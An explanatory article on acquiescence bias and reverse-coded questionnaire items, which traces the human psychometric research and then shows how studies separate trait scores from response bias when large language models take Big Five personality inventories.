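# Acquiescence and Reverse-Coded Items in Language Model Self-Report Tests

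## Rating scales, reverse-coded items and agreement bias in people

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It has worried psychologists since the 1940s, because much of what they know about personality comes from questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with statements about themselves, and some people agree with nearly everything. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models and treat the scores as measures of a model's personality, appetite for risk or wellbeing. Many models also acquiesce, agreeing with both a statement and its opposite. Judging whether their scores mean anything depends on tools that psychologists built for people, especially the reverse-coded item, and psychologists still disagree about how well those tools work.

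### From answers to a trait score

A typical personality item is a short first-person sentence rated on a five-point scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 3 (neither) to 5 (strongly agree). Items are written to measure a trait, which is a stable disposition such as extraversion. A single answer is weak evidence of a trait, because a person may dislike parties only for the noise. Test designers therefore write many items for each trait and average the answers into a score. An instrument is a set of items or a task that measures one trait, and a long questionnaire may contain several instruments.

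The Big Five traits come up most often: openness to experience (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models a 300-item Big Five inventory. They explain its design with two neuroticism items. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it indicates more neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-coded (also called reverse-keyed or false-keyed) because agreeing with it indicates less.

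Before averaging, the scorer has to flip the answers to reverse-coded items so that a high number always means more of the trait. On a 1 to 5 scale, the scorer subtracts each of these answers from six, so a 5 becomes a 1, a 4 becomes a 2, and a 3 stays a 3. The following example uses five imaginary people to show the effects of this scoring.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | "I keep my cool", recoded | Neuroticism score |
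|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Rejects both | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Picks the midpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Three of them get the same score for different reasons, which are visible only in the raw answers. Without "I keep my cool", the person who agrees with both items would have scored 4.0, the same as the worrier.

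A scale is balanced if it has as many reverse-coded items as forward-keyed ones. A constant tendency to agree does not change the average on a balanced scale, because it raises the forward-keyed answers and, after recoding, lowers the others by the same amount. Not all scales are balanced. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) lists two instruments that researchers have given to models: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, where three of the eight extraversion items are reverse-coded, and DOSPERT, a 30-item questionnaire on risk-taking, which has no reverse-coded items.

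### Response styles and the search for the yeasayer

In survey research, a response style is a habit of answering that does not depend on the item's content. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas define eight in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, and most of the research has focused on four of them. Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is a lean towards the agreeing end of the scale, and nay-saying is a lean towards the disagreeing end. On a five-point scale, extreme responding is a preference for 1 and 5, and midpoint responding is a preference for 3. These habits shift averages and can make unrelated attitudes look related. In one data set that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, the correlation between concern for one's health and ethnocentrism fell from .28 to .02 after the analysts controlled for response styles (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one).

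Unlike acquiescence, social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good, depends on the item's content. A person who wants to seem reliable will agree with "I keep my promises" and disagree with "I often break my word". Both answers produce a high score once the second item is recoded, so a balanced scale does not correct this bias.

The history of agreement bias starts with school tests. In 1942 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach observed that some people taking a true-or-false test chose "true" more often than others did, as *Acquiescence Bias* recounts. By 1946 he had a general concept, the response set, which the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* paraphrases as a habit or passing disposition that leads a person to answer differently from how he would answer the same content in another form. (Some later authors keep "response set" for content-dependent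 biases such as social desirability and say "response style" for the rest, which makes the older papers easy to misread.)

Cronbach saw these habits as contamination, but others wondered whether they were informative. *Sex Differences in Extreme Response Style* traces this change of attitude through the literature of the 1950s and 1960s. Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston's 1960 article on "yeasayers and naysayers" treated the tendency to agree as a personality variable and found that yeasayers were more impulsive and more extraverted.

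In 1965, Leonard Rorer's "The Great Response-Style Myth" rejected the idea that response styles express personality. His main evidence was that different measures of acquiescence often correlate only weakly. If acquiescence were a trait, a person who agrees too readily on one questionnaire should do so on the next.

Later data partly support Rorer. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, averaged the correlations between people's acquiescence on two sets of items about different topics, answered in the same sitting. The average was .34 for agree/disagree questions and .16 for yes/no questions, so a general disposition explains only a modest part of what any one questionnaire picks up. People also acquiesce to a more similar degree on items that are close together, which looks more like a mood than a character trait. On the other hand, the tendency is fairly stable over time, with correlations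 of about .75 over one month and .67 over four months, though only about .35 over four years. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas think the evidence of stability might be enough to answer Rorer, but they note that most studies linking response styles to personality measured personality with rating scales, which response styles also affect.

One reply to Rorer does not depend on any of this. John Ray argues in *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (posted online in 2005) that if every item on a scale points the same way, any correlation with the score has at least two explanations, the trait and the tendency to agree. That seems right, and it gives researchers a reason to want reverse-coded items even if they don't believe in a yeasaying personality.

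Krosnick assembled several kinds of evidence that people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, and puts the average effect at about 10%. Across more than forty studies that used opposite statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", the answers correlated at only −.22 on average, whereas perfectly consistent answers would correlate at close to −1. Averaged over seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% rejected both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when it was presented with the alternative. People even favour "agree" when asked to guess the answers to questions they haven't seen.

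Estimates of agreement bias vary a good deal with the sample and the setting. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) collects studies that flagged from 1% to 36% of respondents for answering opposite items too similarly. Zena (2021) found a small bias among 703 Americans who took a Big Five test online. After accounting for the social desirability of each question and the order of the options, the estimated lean toward agreement was 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3, about 3% of its range. Zena suggests that the bias may have been small because the respondents were anonymous and had no interviewer to please.

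### Why people agree with both versions

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference. In the sociologists' account, respondents who see the researcher as their social superior go along with whatever the researcher seems to assert. Krosnick found mixed evidence for both explanations. Some studies report more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many find no relation. Acquiescent people tend to be more sociable and cooperative, but these links are not especially strong.

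Krosnick favors explaining acquiescence by satisficing, which means saving effort by settling for an answer that is good enough. In the milder form, a respondent starts by looking for reasons to agree, as people usually do when they test a claim, and tires before considering reasons to disagree. In the stronger form, the respondent agrees without weighing the claim at all, because agreeing is polite. The theory is Krosnick's own, so his preference for it calls for some caution, but it fits a wide range of findings. Acquiescence is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills, on difficult questions, when respondents are tired, and in telephone interviews than in face-to-face ones. The theory also fits the earliest idea of acquiescence, which *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) describes as a tendency to agree with items that a person doesn't know how to answer. However,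 people do not acquiesce more on topics that matter less to them, which counts against the theory.

People can also contradict themselves without any tendency to agree. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* (van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne, 2013) separates acquiescence from inattention and confusion. An inattentive respondent reads "I am not healthy" as "I am healthy", or draws one large circle around the same answer for the whole page. A confused respondent struggles with the wording. A tired person can easily judge "I am tired", but "I am fit" takes an extra step because the person has to deny it. Children find this especially hard, and *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites rates of confusion over negatively worded items as high as 53% in grades three to five. *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded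 Psychological Scales* points out that inattention, acquiescence and difficulty lead to the same logically inconsistent answers.

### The dispute over reverse-coded items

Reverse-coded items are meant to catch one kind of error but can introduce others. Weijters and Baumgartner (2012), in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, credit them with controlling acquiescence, interrupting thoughtless answering and covering more of a trait, but note that they also lower reliability and make the statistics messier. When analysts look for the dimensions underlying a set of answers, they often find two where the designer intended one, split by the direction of the wording. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite a result that carelessness among just 10% of respondents is enough to create an artificial second dimension.

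Weijters and Baumgartner recommend keeping reverse-coded items but using them with caution. "My life has no clear purpose" only negates "My life has a clear sense of purpose", so it adds no new content and is harder to process. Following their advice, *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* recommends deleting it. An opposite such as "I get distracted very easily", set against "nothing can distract me", avoids the trouble with "no" and "not". Negation and reversal are separate properties: on a scale of sadness, "I am not happy" contains a negation but is forward-keyed. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters use this distinction to explain wrong answers in *Misresponse to survey questions*. Negations are easier to write, and designers mostly use them. One analysis of nearly 2,000 items, cited by van Sonderen and colleagues, found that 81% of the reversed ones were negations.

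Van Sonderen and colleagues would drop reversal. They gave 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease a 20-item fatigue questionnaire, in which half the items describe fitness ("I feel fit") and half fatigue ("I tire easily"). They compared pairs of items that matched in content but ran in opposite directions with pairs that ran in the same direction but differed slightly in content. If reversal did no harm, the pairs with matching content should correlate more strongly, but they did not do so consistently. The average correlation across ten pairs of each kind was .63 for matching content and .65 for matching direction, and the share of patients whose recoded answers lay three or more points apart was 5.4% and 5.0% respectively. These small differences suggest that reversal gained nothing in this sample, but they are weak evidence that it did harm.

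Their logical argument is stronger. Take two people who agree with every item, one exhausted and one perfectly fit. A questionnaire with only fatigue items gives both a 5, which is right for the exhausted person and four points off for the fit one. A balanced questionnaire gives both a 3, which is two points off for each, so the total error is the same.

But this holds only for people who agree with items regardless of their content. Suppose someone's honest answers would be 4 to the fatigue items and 2 to the fitness items, but they rate every item one point too high. Their answers are 5 and 3, the 3 stays a 3 after recoding, and the average is 4, which is correct. The fatigue items alone would have given 5. So whether balancing a scale helps depends on whether acquiescence replaces a person's real answer or is added to it.

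*Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* notes that if a scale seems to have two dimensions when it includes reverse-coded items, removing those items does not settle how many dimensions it has. It only makes the question harder to notice.

The fatigue study compared items with one another, but a shared bias can make items agree. A better test is criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts something outside the questionnaire. In *True or False?*, Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019) measured this for 12,987 students at 425 public schools in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. The students answered a balanced questionnaire on five traits similar to the Big Five. The researchers scored the forward-keyed and reverse-coded halves of each scale separately and correlated each half's scores with standardized test results.

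On average, the reverse-coded halves correlated much more strongly than the forward-keyed halves with language scores (.21 against .08) and mathematics scores (.17 against .08). Primi and colleagues then estimated each student's acquiescence by averaging the student's unrecoded answers to 54 pairs of opposite items, and subtracted that average from every answer. After this correction, both halves correlated at .17 with language scores and .15 with mathematics scores.

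This is because students who acquiesce more tend to do slightly worse on tests. Agreeing with forward-keyed items gives them high scores for qualities such as conscientiousness, which hides the real link between those qualities and achievement. Agreeing with reverse-coded items gives them low scores, which exaggerates the link. Cronbach predicted something close to this in 1946, when he argued that a weak student who guesses "true" gets the true items right and the false ones wrong, so the false items separate students better. The .21 from reverse-coded items was therefore too high and the .08 from forward-keyed items too low, so reverse-coded items are not simply better.

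The study does show that the correction is worth making, and it requires items that run both ways. The two halves of a scale correlated at only .26 before the correction, as if they measured different things, and at .70 afterwards. The average student in this sample did not lean towards agreement, with a mean answer of 2.92 on the five-point scale. The distortion came from differences between students, some of whom leaned towards agreement and some towards disagreement. Adults may need the correction less, since earlier work cited by Primi and colleagues found that these differences shrink by about half between the ages of 10 and 20.

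### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Studying language models requires some choices that studying people does not. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any input it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction, the rating scale and an item. The researcher can open a new conversation for each item, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, or present all the items in a single conversation, much as a person works down a page. The researcher can then record the digit the model generates, or read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" directly.

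In their main condition Meyer and colleagues used a fresh conversation for each item, told the model to act as a respondent and to output only a valid answer, and always took the most probable response instead of sampling at random. For the open-weight models they also ran versions with the earlier items visible, with probabilities in place of generated text, and with the order of the options flipped. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* relies on probabilities alone. Its score is the logarithm of the odds of agreement (4 or 5) against disagreement (1 or 2), with the midpoint left out:

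$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_4 + p_5}{p_1 + p_2}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of .05, .10, .25, .40 and .20 to the digits 1 to 5. A researcher who records the most probable answer writes down a 4. The probability method gives ln(.60/.15), or about 1.39, which is flipped to −1.39 for a reverse-coded item. Unlike the single digit, the probabilities preserve how close the model came to a different answer. Meyer and colleagues count each model as one respondent, so their 56 models correspond to 56 people in a human study.

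## What counts as agreeing with both an item and its opposite

Many people worry about things and still stay calm, so someone who agrees with both a neuroticism item about worrying and one about staying calm may be telling the truth, even though the items are scored as opposites. Whether a language model has contradicted itself on a questionnaire therefore depends on how the items are worded. The usual example is a model that agrees it is both extraverted and introverted, which is closer to a real contradiction than agreeing with both items in many of the pairs in actual questionnaires.

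### Negations, polar opposites and loose opposites

In logic, two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, as with "alive" and "dead". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, nothing is both small and large, but many things are neither. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* applies this distinction to questionnaires and argues that psychologists often call an answer inconsistent when it conflicts only with their statistical model.

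"I am talkative" and "I am not talkative" are contradictories, or strict negations. "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" are polar opposites, which are contraries because a person can fall in between. Loose opposites are not contraries, because both can be true of the same person. For example, the 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of personality items, has "Am the life of the party" and "Am quiet around strangers" on the same extraversion scale. Someone who is lively among friends and quiet among strangers should agree with both.

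| Pair | Example | Agreeing with both | Rejecting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negation | "I am talkative", "I am not talkative" | Contradictory | Contradictory |
| Polar opposites | "I am extraverted", "I am introverted" | Contradictory if the agreement is firm | Reasonable for someone in the middle |
| Polar opposites, both negated | "I am not tall", "I am not short" | Reasonable for someone in the middle | Contradictory |
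| Loose opposites | "I am the life of the party", "I am quiet around strangers" | Reasonable | Reasonable |

A person of average height can reject both "I am tall" and "I am short", and accept both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", without being confused. In *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* (2021), Kam and colleagues tested this explanation on people's reports of their own height. As they had predicted, the mismatch between answers to regular and reversed items was largest for people near the middle of the height range and shrank towards either end.

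Finding double agreement mostly among people whose honest answers are near the midpoint does not rule out a habit of agreeing, because a habit that adds a point to every answer would produce the same pattern. The direction of the answers is better evidence. An honest person of average height rejects both "I am tall" and "I am short" but accepts both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", whereas a habit of agreeing pushes both pairs towards double agreement. Agreeing with two plain polar opposites is therefore harder to excuse than rejecting both.

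Mild agreement with both items can be consistent. On IPIP's scale a 4 means "moderately accurate", and a person in the middle might find "extraverted" and "introverted" each moderately accurate, meaning a bit of both. Two 5s can't be read this way, and if one item strictly negates the other, even two 4s conflict. Two 3s are compatible with every kind of pair, but they are uninformative, since a 3 can come from a person who is in the middle, can't decide, or thinks the item doesn't apply.

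Someone can honestly agree with both an item and its strict negation if the trait varies with the setting. A teacher may be talkative in class but not at home, and each item may bring a different setting to mind. Under IPIP's instructions, people describe themselves as they generally are now, compared with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, which reduces the ambiguity. The same instructions are much more ambiguous for a language model, because it has no obvious peers of this kind and "generally" would have to cover every sort of conversation it might have.

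Readers do not always take a negation literally. According to *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, people infer "I am small" from "I am not big" more readily than they infer "I am big" from "I am not small". A moderately talkative person who reads "I am not talkative" as "I am quiet" can reject both that item and "I am talkative". Rejecting both an item and its strict negation is therefore sometimes reasonable, but this does not justify agreeing with both.

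Baumgartner and colleagues measured how much the choice of words matters in extraversion items. They used "outgoing", "sociable" and "full of energy" as reference items and estimated a loading for each item, which is how strongly its answers follow the underlying trait. Ignoring direction, the loadings were 1.17 for "talkative", 0.75 for "not talkative", 0.36 for "quiet" and 0.45 for "not quiet". "Quiet" is therefore a poor opposite of "talkative". Reversal cannot explain the low loading for "not quiet", because agreeing with it indicates more extraversion, just as agreeing with "talkative" does. Quietness seems to be a partly different quality from a lack of talkativeness.

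### Why many pairs are better evidence than one

One inconsistent pair of answers is almost no evidence about a particular respondent, because it has many innocent explanations and ordinary people often give such answers. Swain and colleagues, in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008), counted a misresponse whenever someone answered an item and its reversal on the same side of the midpoint. This happened about 20% of the time across four experiments and a set of published data. They attribute it to the difficulty people have in checking a reversed statement against their beliefs, and think acquiescence and inattention fit the pattern less well. An older suggestion, which *Double agreement with reversed items* (1970) credits to the psychologist Milton Rokeach, is that some people feel only a weak need for logical consistency.

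Many pairs are more informative than one because accidents of wording push answers in different directions and tend to cancel out. Consistent answers to a pair of opposites on a five-point scale add up to 6. Suppose an unbiased respondent's answers typically miss this total by about 2 points in either direction. A total of 8, from two 4s, would then be unremarkable. But if the misses are independent, the average total over 25 pairs will typically miss 6 by only 2/√25, or 0.4 points. A respondent whose average is still 2 points too high almost certainly has some general tendency to choose high answers.

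Averaging over many pairs removes only the agreement that happens by chance, though. If most pairs on a questionnaire are loose opposites that people can honestly accept together, honest respondents will have a high average no matter how many pairs there are. A researcher therefore needs to know how ordinary people answer the same items.

*Careless responding detection revisited* describes the psychometric antonym index, which defines opposites by how people actually answer items and so avoids most arguments about whether two items are logical opposites. The analyst first picks pairs of items with strong negative correlations, for instance stronger than −.60, ideally using data from careful respondents. For each new respondent, the analyst then correlates the answers to one side of these pairs with the answers to the other. Careful people get a clearly negative value, and careless people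 get a higher one.

The correlation between a person's answers to items and to their opposites measures carelessness, and it can miss acquiescence altogether. Someone who answers every item one point too high keeps the same negative correlation, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. If someone answers 5 to everything, their answers don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

### The agree bias index

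Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure that does register a constant lean. Their agree bias index is the mean recoded score on the forward-keyed items minus the mean recoded score on the reverse-coded items. Forward-keyed answers need no flipping, so on a 1 to 5 scale the index is

$$\text{agree bias} = \bar{F} - (6 - \bar{R}) = \bar{F} + \bar{R} - 6$$

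where $\bar{F}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the mean raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-coded items.

A respondent who answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" has recoded answers of 4 and 2, which give an index of 2. A bot that always answers 5 has recoded answers of 5 and 1 and an index of 4, the highest possible value. A bot that always answers 1 gets −4. An extravert who answers 5 and 1 gets 0, because both recoded answers are 5.

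An index of 0 is weak evidence that a respondent answered thoughtfully, since one who always picks the midpoint also gets 0, and one who picks at random gets roughly 0 over many items. A value other than 0 doesn't always indicate a bias either. A person of average height who answers 2 to both "I am tall" and "I am short" gets −2, and the same person gets +2 by answering 4 to both "I am not tall" and "I am not short".

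Items also differ in how extreme they are. Two of the agreeableness items in the IPIP questionnaire are "Have a soft heart", which is forward-keyed, and "Insult people", which is reverse-coded. A kind person might answer 4 to the first and 1 to the second, which is harsher. Recoding turns the 1 into a 5, so the index is −1 even though the person has no tendency to disagree.

Pooling items across traits can also create a false bias. The 50 items are almost evenly split, with 26 forward-keyed and 24 reverse-coded, but the individual scales are not. The scale for intellect and imagination has seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-coded ones, whereas emotional stability (the opposite pole of neuroticism) has two forward-keyed and eight reverse-coded. An inventive but anxious person might have recoded answers of 4 on every intellect item, 2 on every emotional stability item and 3 on everything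 else. These answers are perfectly consistent, and the index for each trait is 0. Pooling all 50 items nevertheless gives a forward-keyed mean of 3.19 and a reverse-coded mean of 2.79, for an index of 0.40. Computing the index for each trait before averaging avoids this.

### The 2023 experiment

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the 50 IPIP items to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. They presented the experiment that year in an early version of *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*

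The average index for humans was near zero. GPT-4 had an index of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had indices of about 1.5. The agree bias was statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 but not for GPT-4. With the two kinds of item weighted equally, an index of 1.5 means the average raw answer was 3.75, three-quarters of a point above the midpoint. GPT-4's average raw answer was 3.3.

The paper illustrates its result with "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted", but the questionnaire contains no such pair. A few of its items come close to strict negation, such as "Have a vivid imagination" and "Do not have a good imagination". "Seldom feel blue" and "Often feel blue" can't both be true, but both are false for someone who sometimes feels blue. Many other pairs are compatible. People who like order do leave their belongings around, and a person may dislike drawing attention to themselves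 but not mind being the center of attention. A model could agree with both items in many of these pairs without contradicting itself.

The million people answered the same loosely opposed items without leaning towards agreement on average, so the looseness of the items alone does not explain why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did. People varied around that average, but Sühr and colleagues judge the models' bias to be unusually high even for an individual. In a separate factor analysis, they also found that the models' answers did not sort into five traits as people's do. They suggest that training on human feedback may cause the agreement. Meyer and colleagues have since found that a lean towards one end of the scale accounts for most of the differences between models.

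GPT-4's result is harder to interpret because its index rests on only 50 items. Having a million human respondents makes the human average very precise, but it doesn't make the model's index more precise. Repeating the questions helps little, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time when Sühr and colleagues tried three settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. An index of 0.6 could reflect a mild tendency to agree or the peculiarities of these items, so the lack of significance does not show that GPT-4 had no bias.

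When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did not give a valid option, Sühr and colleagues recorded a 3. If a model declines both kinds of item equally often, this pulls the index towards zero and understates the bias. For example, a model with a true index of 1.5 that declines half the items would score 0.75.

Uneven refusals can do the reverse. Suppose a model answers 5 to "Sympathize with others' feelings" but declines to rate "Insult people", which it would otherwise have rated 1. Its index on this pair is 2 instead of 0. Llama 2's result does not have this problem, because Sühr and colleagues read the probabilities the model assigned to the valid options and rescaled them to sum to one.

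Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* by controlling the wording of every pair. They collected 693 statements from 39 instruments and removed any explicit negations. They then reversed each statement in two ways, once by inserting a word such as "not" and once by rephrasing it without a negation word. The models had to reply yes or no. Negation consistency was the share of statements for which the reply flipped when the meaning did, so a model that always says yes scores 0 and one that guesses scores about .5.

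Ten of the 15 models in this test scored close to .5 or lower. All 15 did worse on the rephrased statements than on the ones with an added negation. Shu and colleagues suggest that rephrasing shifts the meaning slightly and requires more understanding, while adding "not" can be enough to flip the answer. Part of the gap may also be legitimate, because a rephrased statement is often a contrary of the original, so a model can sensibly answer "no" to both. This does not explain the low scores on direct negations.

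GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the five models that did better on both kinds of reversal. This is compatible with GPT-3.5's high agree bias, because Shu and colleagues set the threshold for a consistent model at .6, and a model that just passes it still fails to flip its reply on 40% of the statements. Apart from those two, the models were small even for 2023, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Ten of the models were also told who they were. Even "You are a normal person" lowered negation consistency on average, although a description should have raised it if the contradictions arose because a model has no settled self to describe. Describing the model as an extravert made its answers more consistent on extraversion items but less consistent on many others.

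Negation consistency counts agreeing with both an item and its opposite as the same failure as disagreeing with both, so a low score does not show whether a model tends to agree, tends to disagree, or answers at random. The agree bias index shows which way a model leans, but it cannot distinguish a model with no lean from one that answers at random.

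## Separating a trait from a preference for one end of the scale

Every answer on a rating scale reflects both the respondent's level of the trait and their preference for one end of the scale, so a single answer can't show how much each contributed. Researchers can separate them by comparing average answers across many forward-keyed and reverse-coded items, because the trait moves the two averages in opposite directions while the preference moves both in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues built a measurement model on this idea and used it to compare 56 language models with 20,993 people.

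### From single answers to a trait and a bias

In the measurement model, an answer starts at the midpoint of the scale. The respondent's trait then moves it up on a forward-keyed item or down by the same amount on a reverse-coded one. The response bias adds a fixed amount to every answer, whatever the item says, and noise covers everything else. In symbols, an answer $x$ is

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

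where $m$ is the midpoint (3 on a 1 to 5 scale), $\theta$ is the respondent's trait level on that same scale, $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-coded one, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. A positive $b$ is a lean towards high numbers, which on an agreement scale means yea-saying, and a negative $b$ means nay-saying.

Without noise, a respondent with a neuroticism level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would answer "I worry about things" with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and "I keep my cool" with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

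Over many items the noise roughly averages out. The mean raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-coded items, $\bar{F}$ and $\bar{R}$, are then

$$\bar{F} = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{R} = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for each gives the two estimates:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{F} - \bar{R}), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{F} + \bar{R}) - m$$

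Suppose a model's answers average 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.6 on reverse-coded items before recoding. Half the difference is 0.2, and adding this to the scale's midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 3.2. Half the sum is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the bias estimate is 0.8. Using only the forward-keyed items would have given a trait score of 4.0, and using only the reverse-coded items would have given 2.4 after recoding. These scores are 0.8 above and 0.8 below the estimate of 3.2.

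On this scale, Sühr and colleagues' agree bias index is $\bar{F} + \bar{R} - 6$, which is twice $\hat{b}$. Their index of 1.5 for GPT-3.5 therefore corresponds to a bias of 0.75 points per answer.

If a model answers 4 to every item, both averages are 4, the bias estimate is 1 and the trait estimate is 3. The trait estimate is also 3 if the model always answers 1 or always answers 5. None of these estimates measures the trait. A large bias estimate reveals such a model, unless the model always picks the midpoint.

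Unlike an ordinary score, the trait estimate gives the two averages equal weight even if the scale has more items of one kind. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-coded items, so a tenth of the bias would remain in an ordinary score, and the respondent in the example would get 3.28 instead of 3.2.

### What the correlation between the two averages reveals

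The same equations can show what makes respondents in a group differ. If they differ only in how neurotic they are, those with high forward-keyed averages have low reverse-coded averages, so the two averages correlate negatively. If they differ only in how strongly they lean towards one end of the scale, both averages rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive.

Usually people differ in both ways. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance of the trait across respondents and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the bias. The bias enters both averages with a plus sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs, so

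$$\text{Cov}(\bar{F}, \bar{R}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The correlation is therefore negative when traits vary more than biases, and positive when biases vary more. If trait and bias are unrelated, each average has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation $\rho$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

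Adding 1 to both sides leaves $2\sigma_b^2$ on top, and halving the result gives the bias share, which is the part of the systematic variation between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\text{bias share} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The share is 0 when the correlation is −1, one half when it is 0, and 1 when it is +1. Leftover noise adds independent variation to each average, which pulls the correlation towards 0 and the share towards one half. Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible with at least 24 items of each kind per trait, as in this inventory.

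Loosely opposed items can raise everyone's agree bias index, but a shift that affects all respondents equally doesn't change this correlation.

### The results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues used 46 open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and 10 proprietary models, available only through their owners' services. The open-weight set consists of nearly all the assistant models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on the sharing site Hugging Face. The proprietary set has three Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT-5.4 models from OpenAI, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one model each from Google and xAI.

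Each model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300, worded as they are for people. The test has 60 items for each Big Five trait, and between 40% and 60% of them are reverse-coded. The models answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero. The human answers came from an existing data set.

The table gives the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-coded averages for each trait.

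| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

All five correlations are positive for the models and negative for people. They correspond to bias shares of 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people.

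Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Four of them have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth, TildeOpen-30b, has 30 billion. These models lie exactly on the line that pure bias would produce, but the correlations stay positive without them. They fall to between +.55 and +.74, which still implies bias shares of roughly 78% to 87%. The lowest end of any 95% confidence interval for the remaining 51 models is +.32, or a bias share of 66%.

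Those intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because Meyer and colleagues count Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B as separate respondents, and models from one developer may give more similar answers than unrelated people would. But the gap between the models and people is so large that wider intervals would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

A positive correlation could also arise if models misread negations. A model that reads "I do not like parties" as "I like parties" gives similar answers to both, even if it has no preference for high or low numbers. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only reverse-coded items without a negation, the correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

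Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps much the same direction and size within an inventory, which looks more like a general habit. If models instead responded to an item's topic and ignored whether it was reverse-coded, they would give high ratings to anything about parties and low ratings to anything about worry, and each trait would have its own apparent bias.

Some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so "acquiescence", the tendency to agree, describes only some of them.

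### A large share of small differences

The bias share compares the variation in bias with the variation in traits. A share of 85% can result from biases that differ a lot or from traits that hardly differ, so it doesn't show how biased the models are.

Both probably contribute here. On the personality scales, the models' biases averaged 0.30 points in absolute size. If the biases follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is about 0.38 points, and a bias share of 85% then implies that the trait estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points. If the models had the same biases but their traits had a standard deviation of 1 point, the bias share would be 13%, within the range for people.

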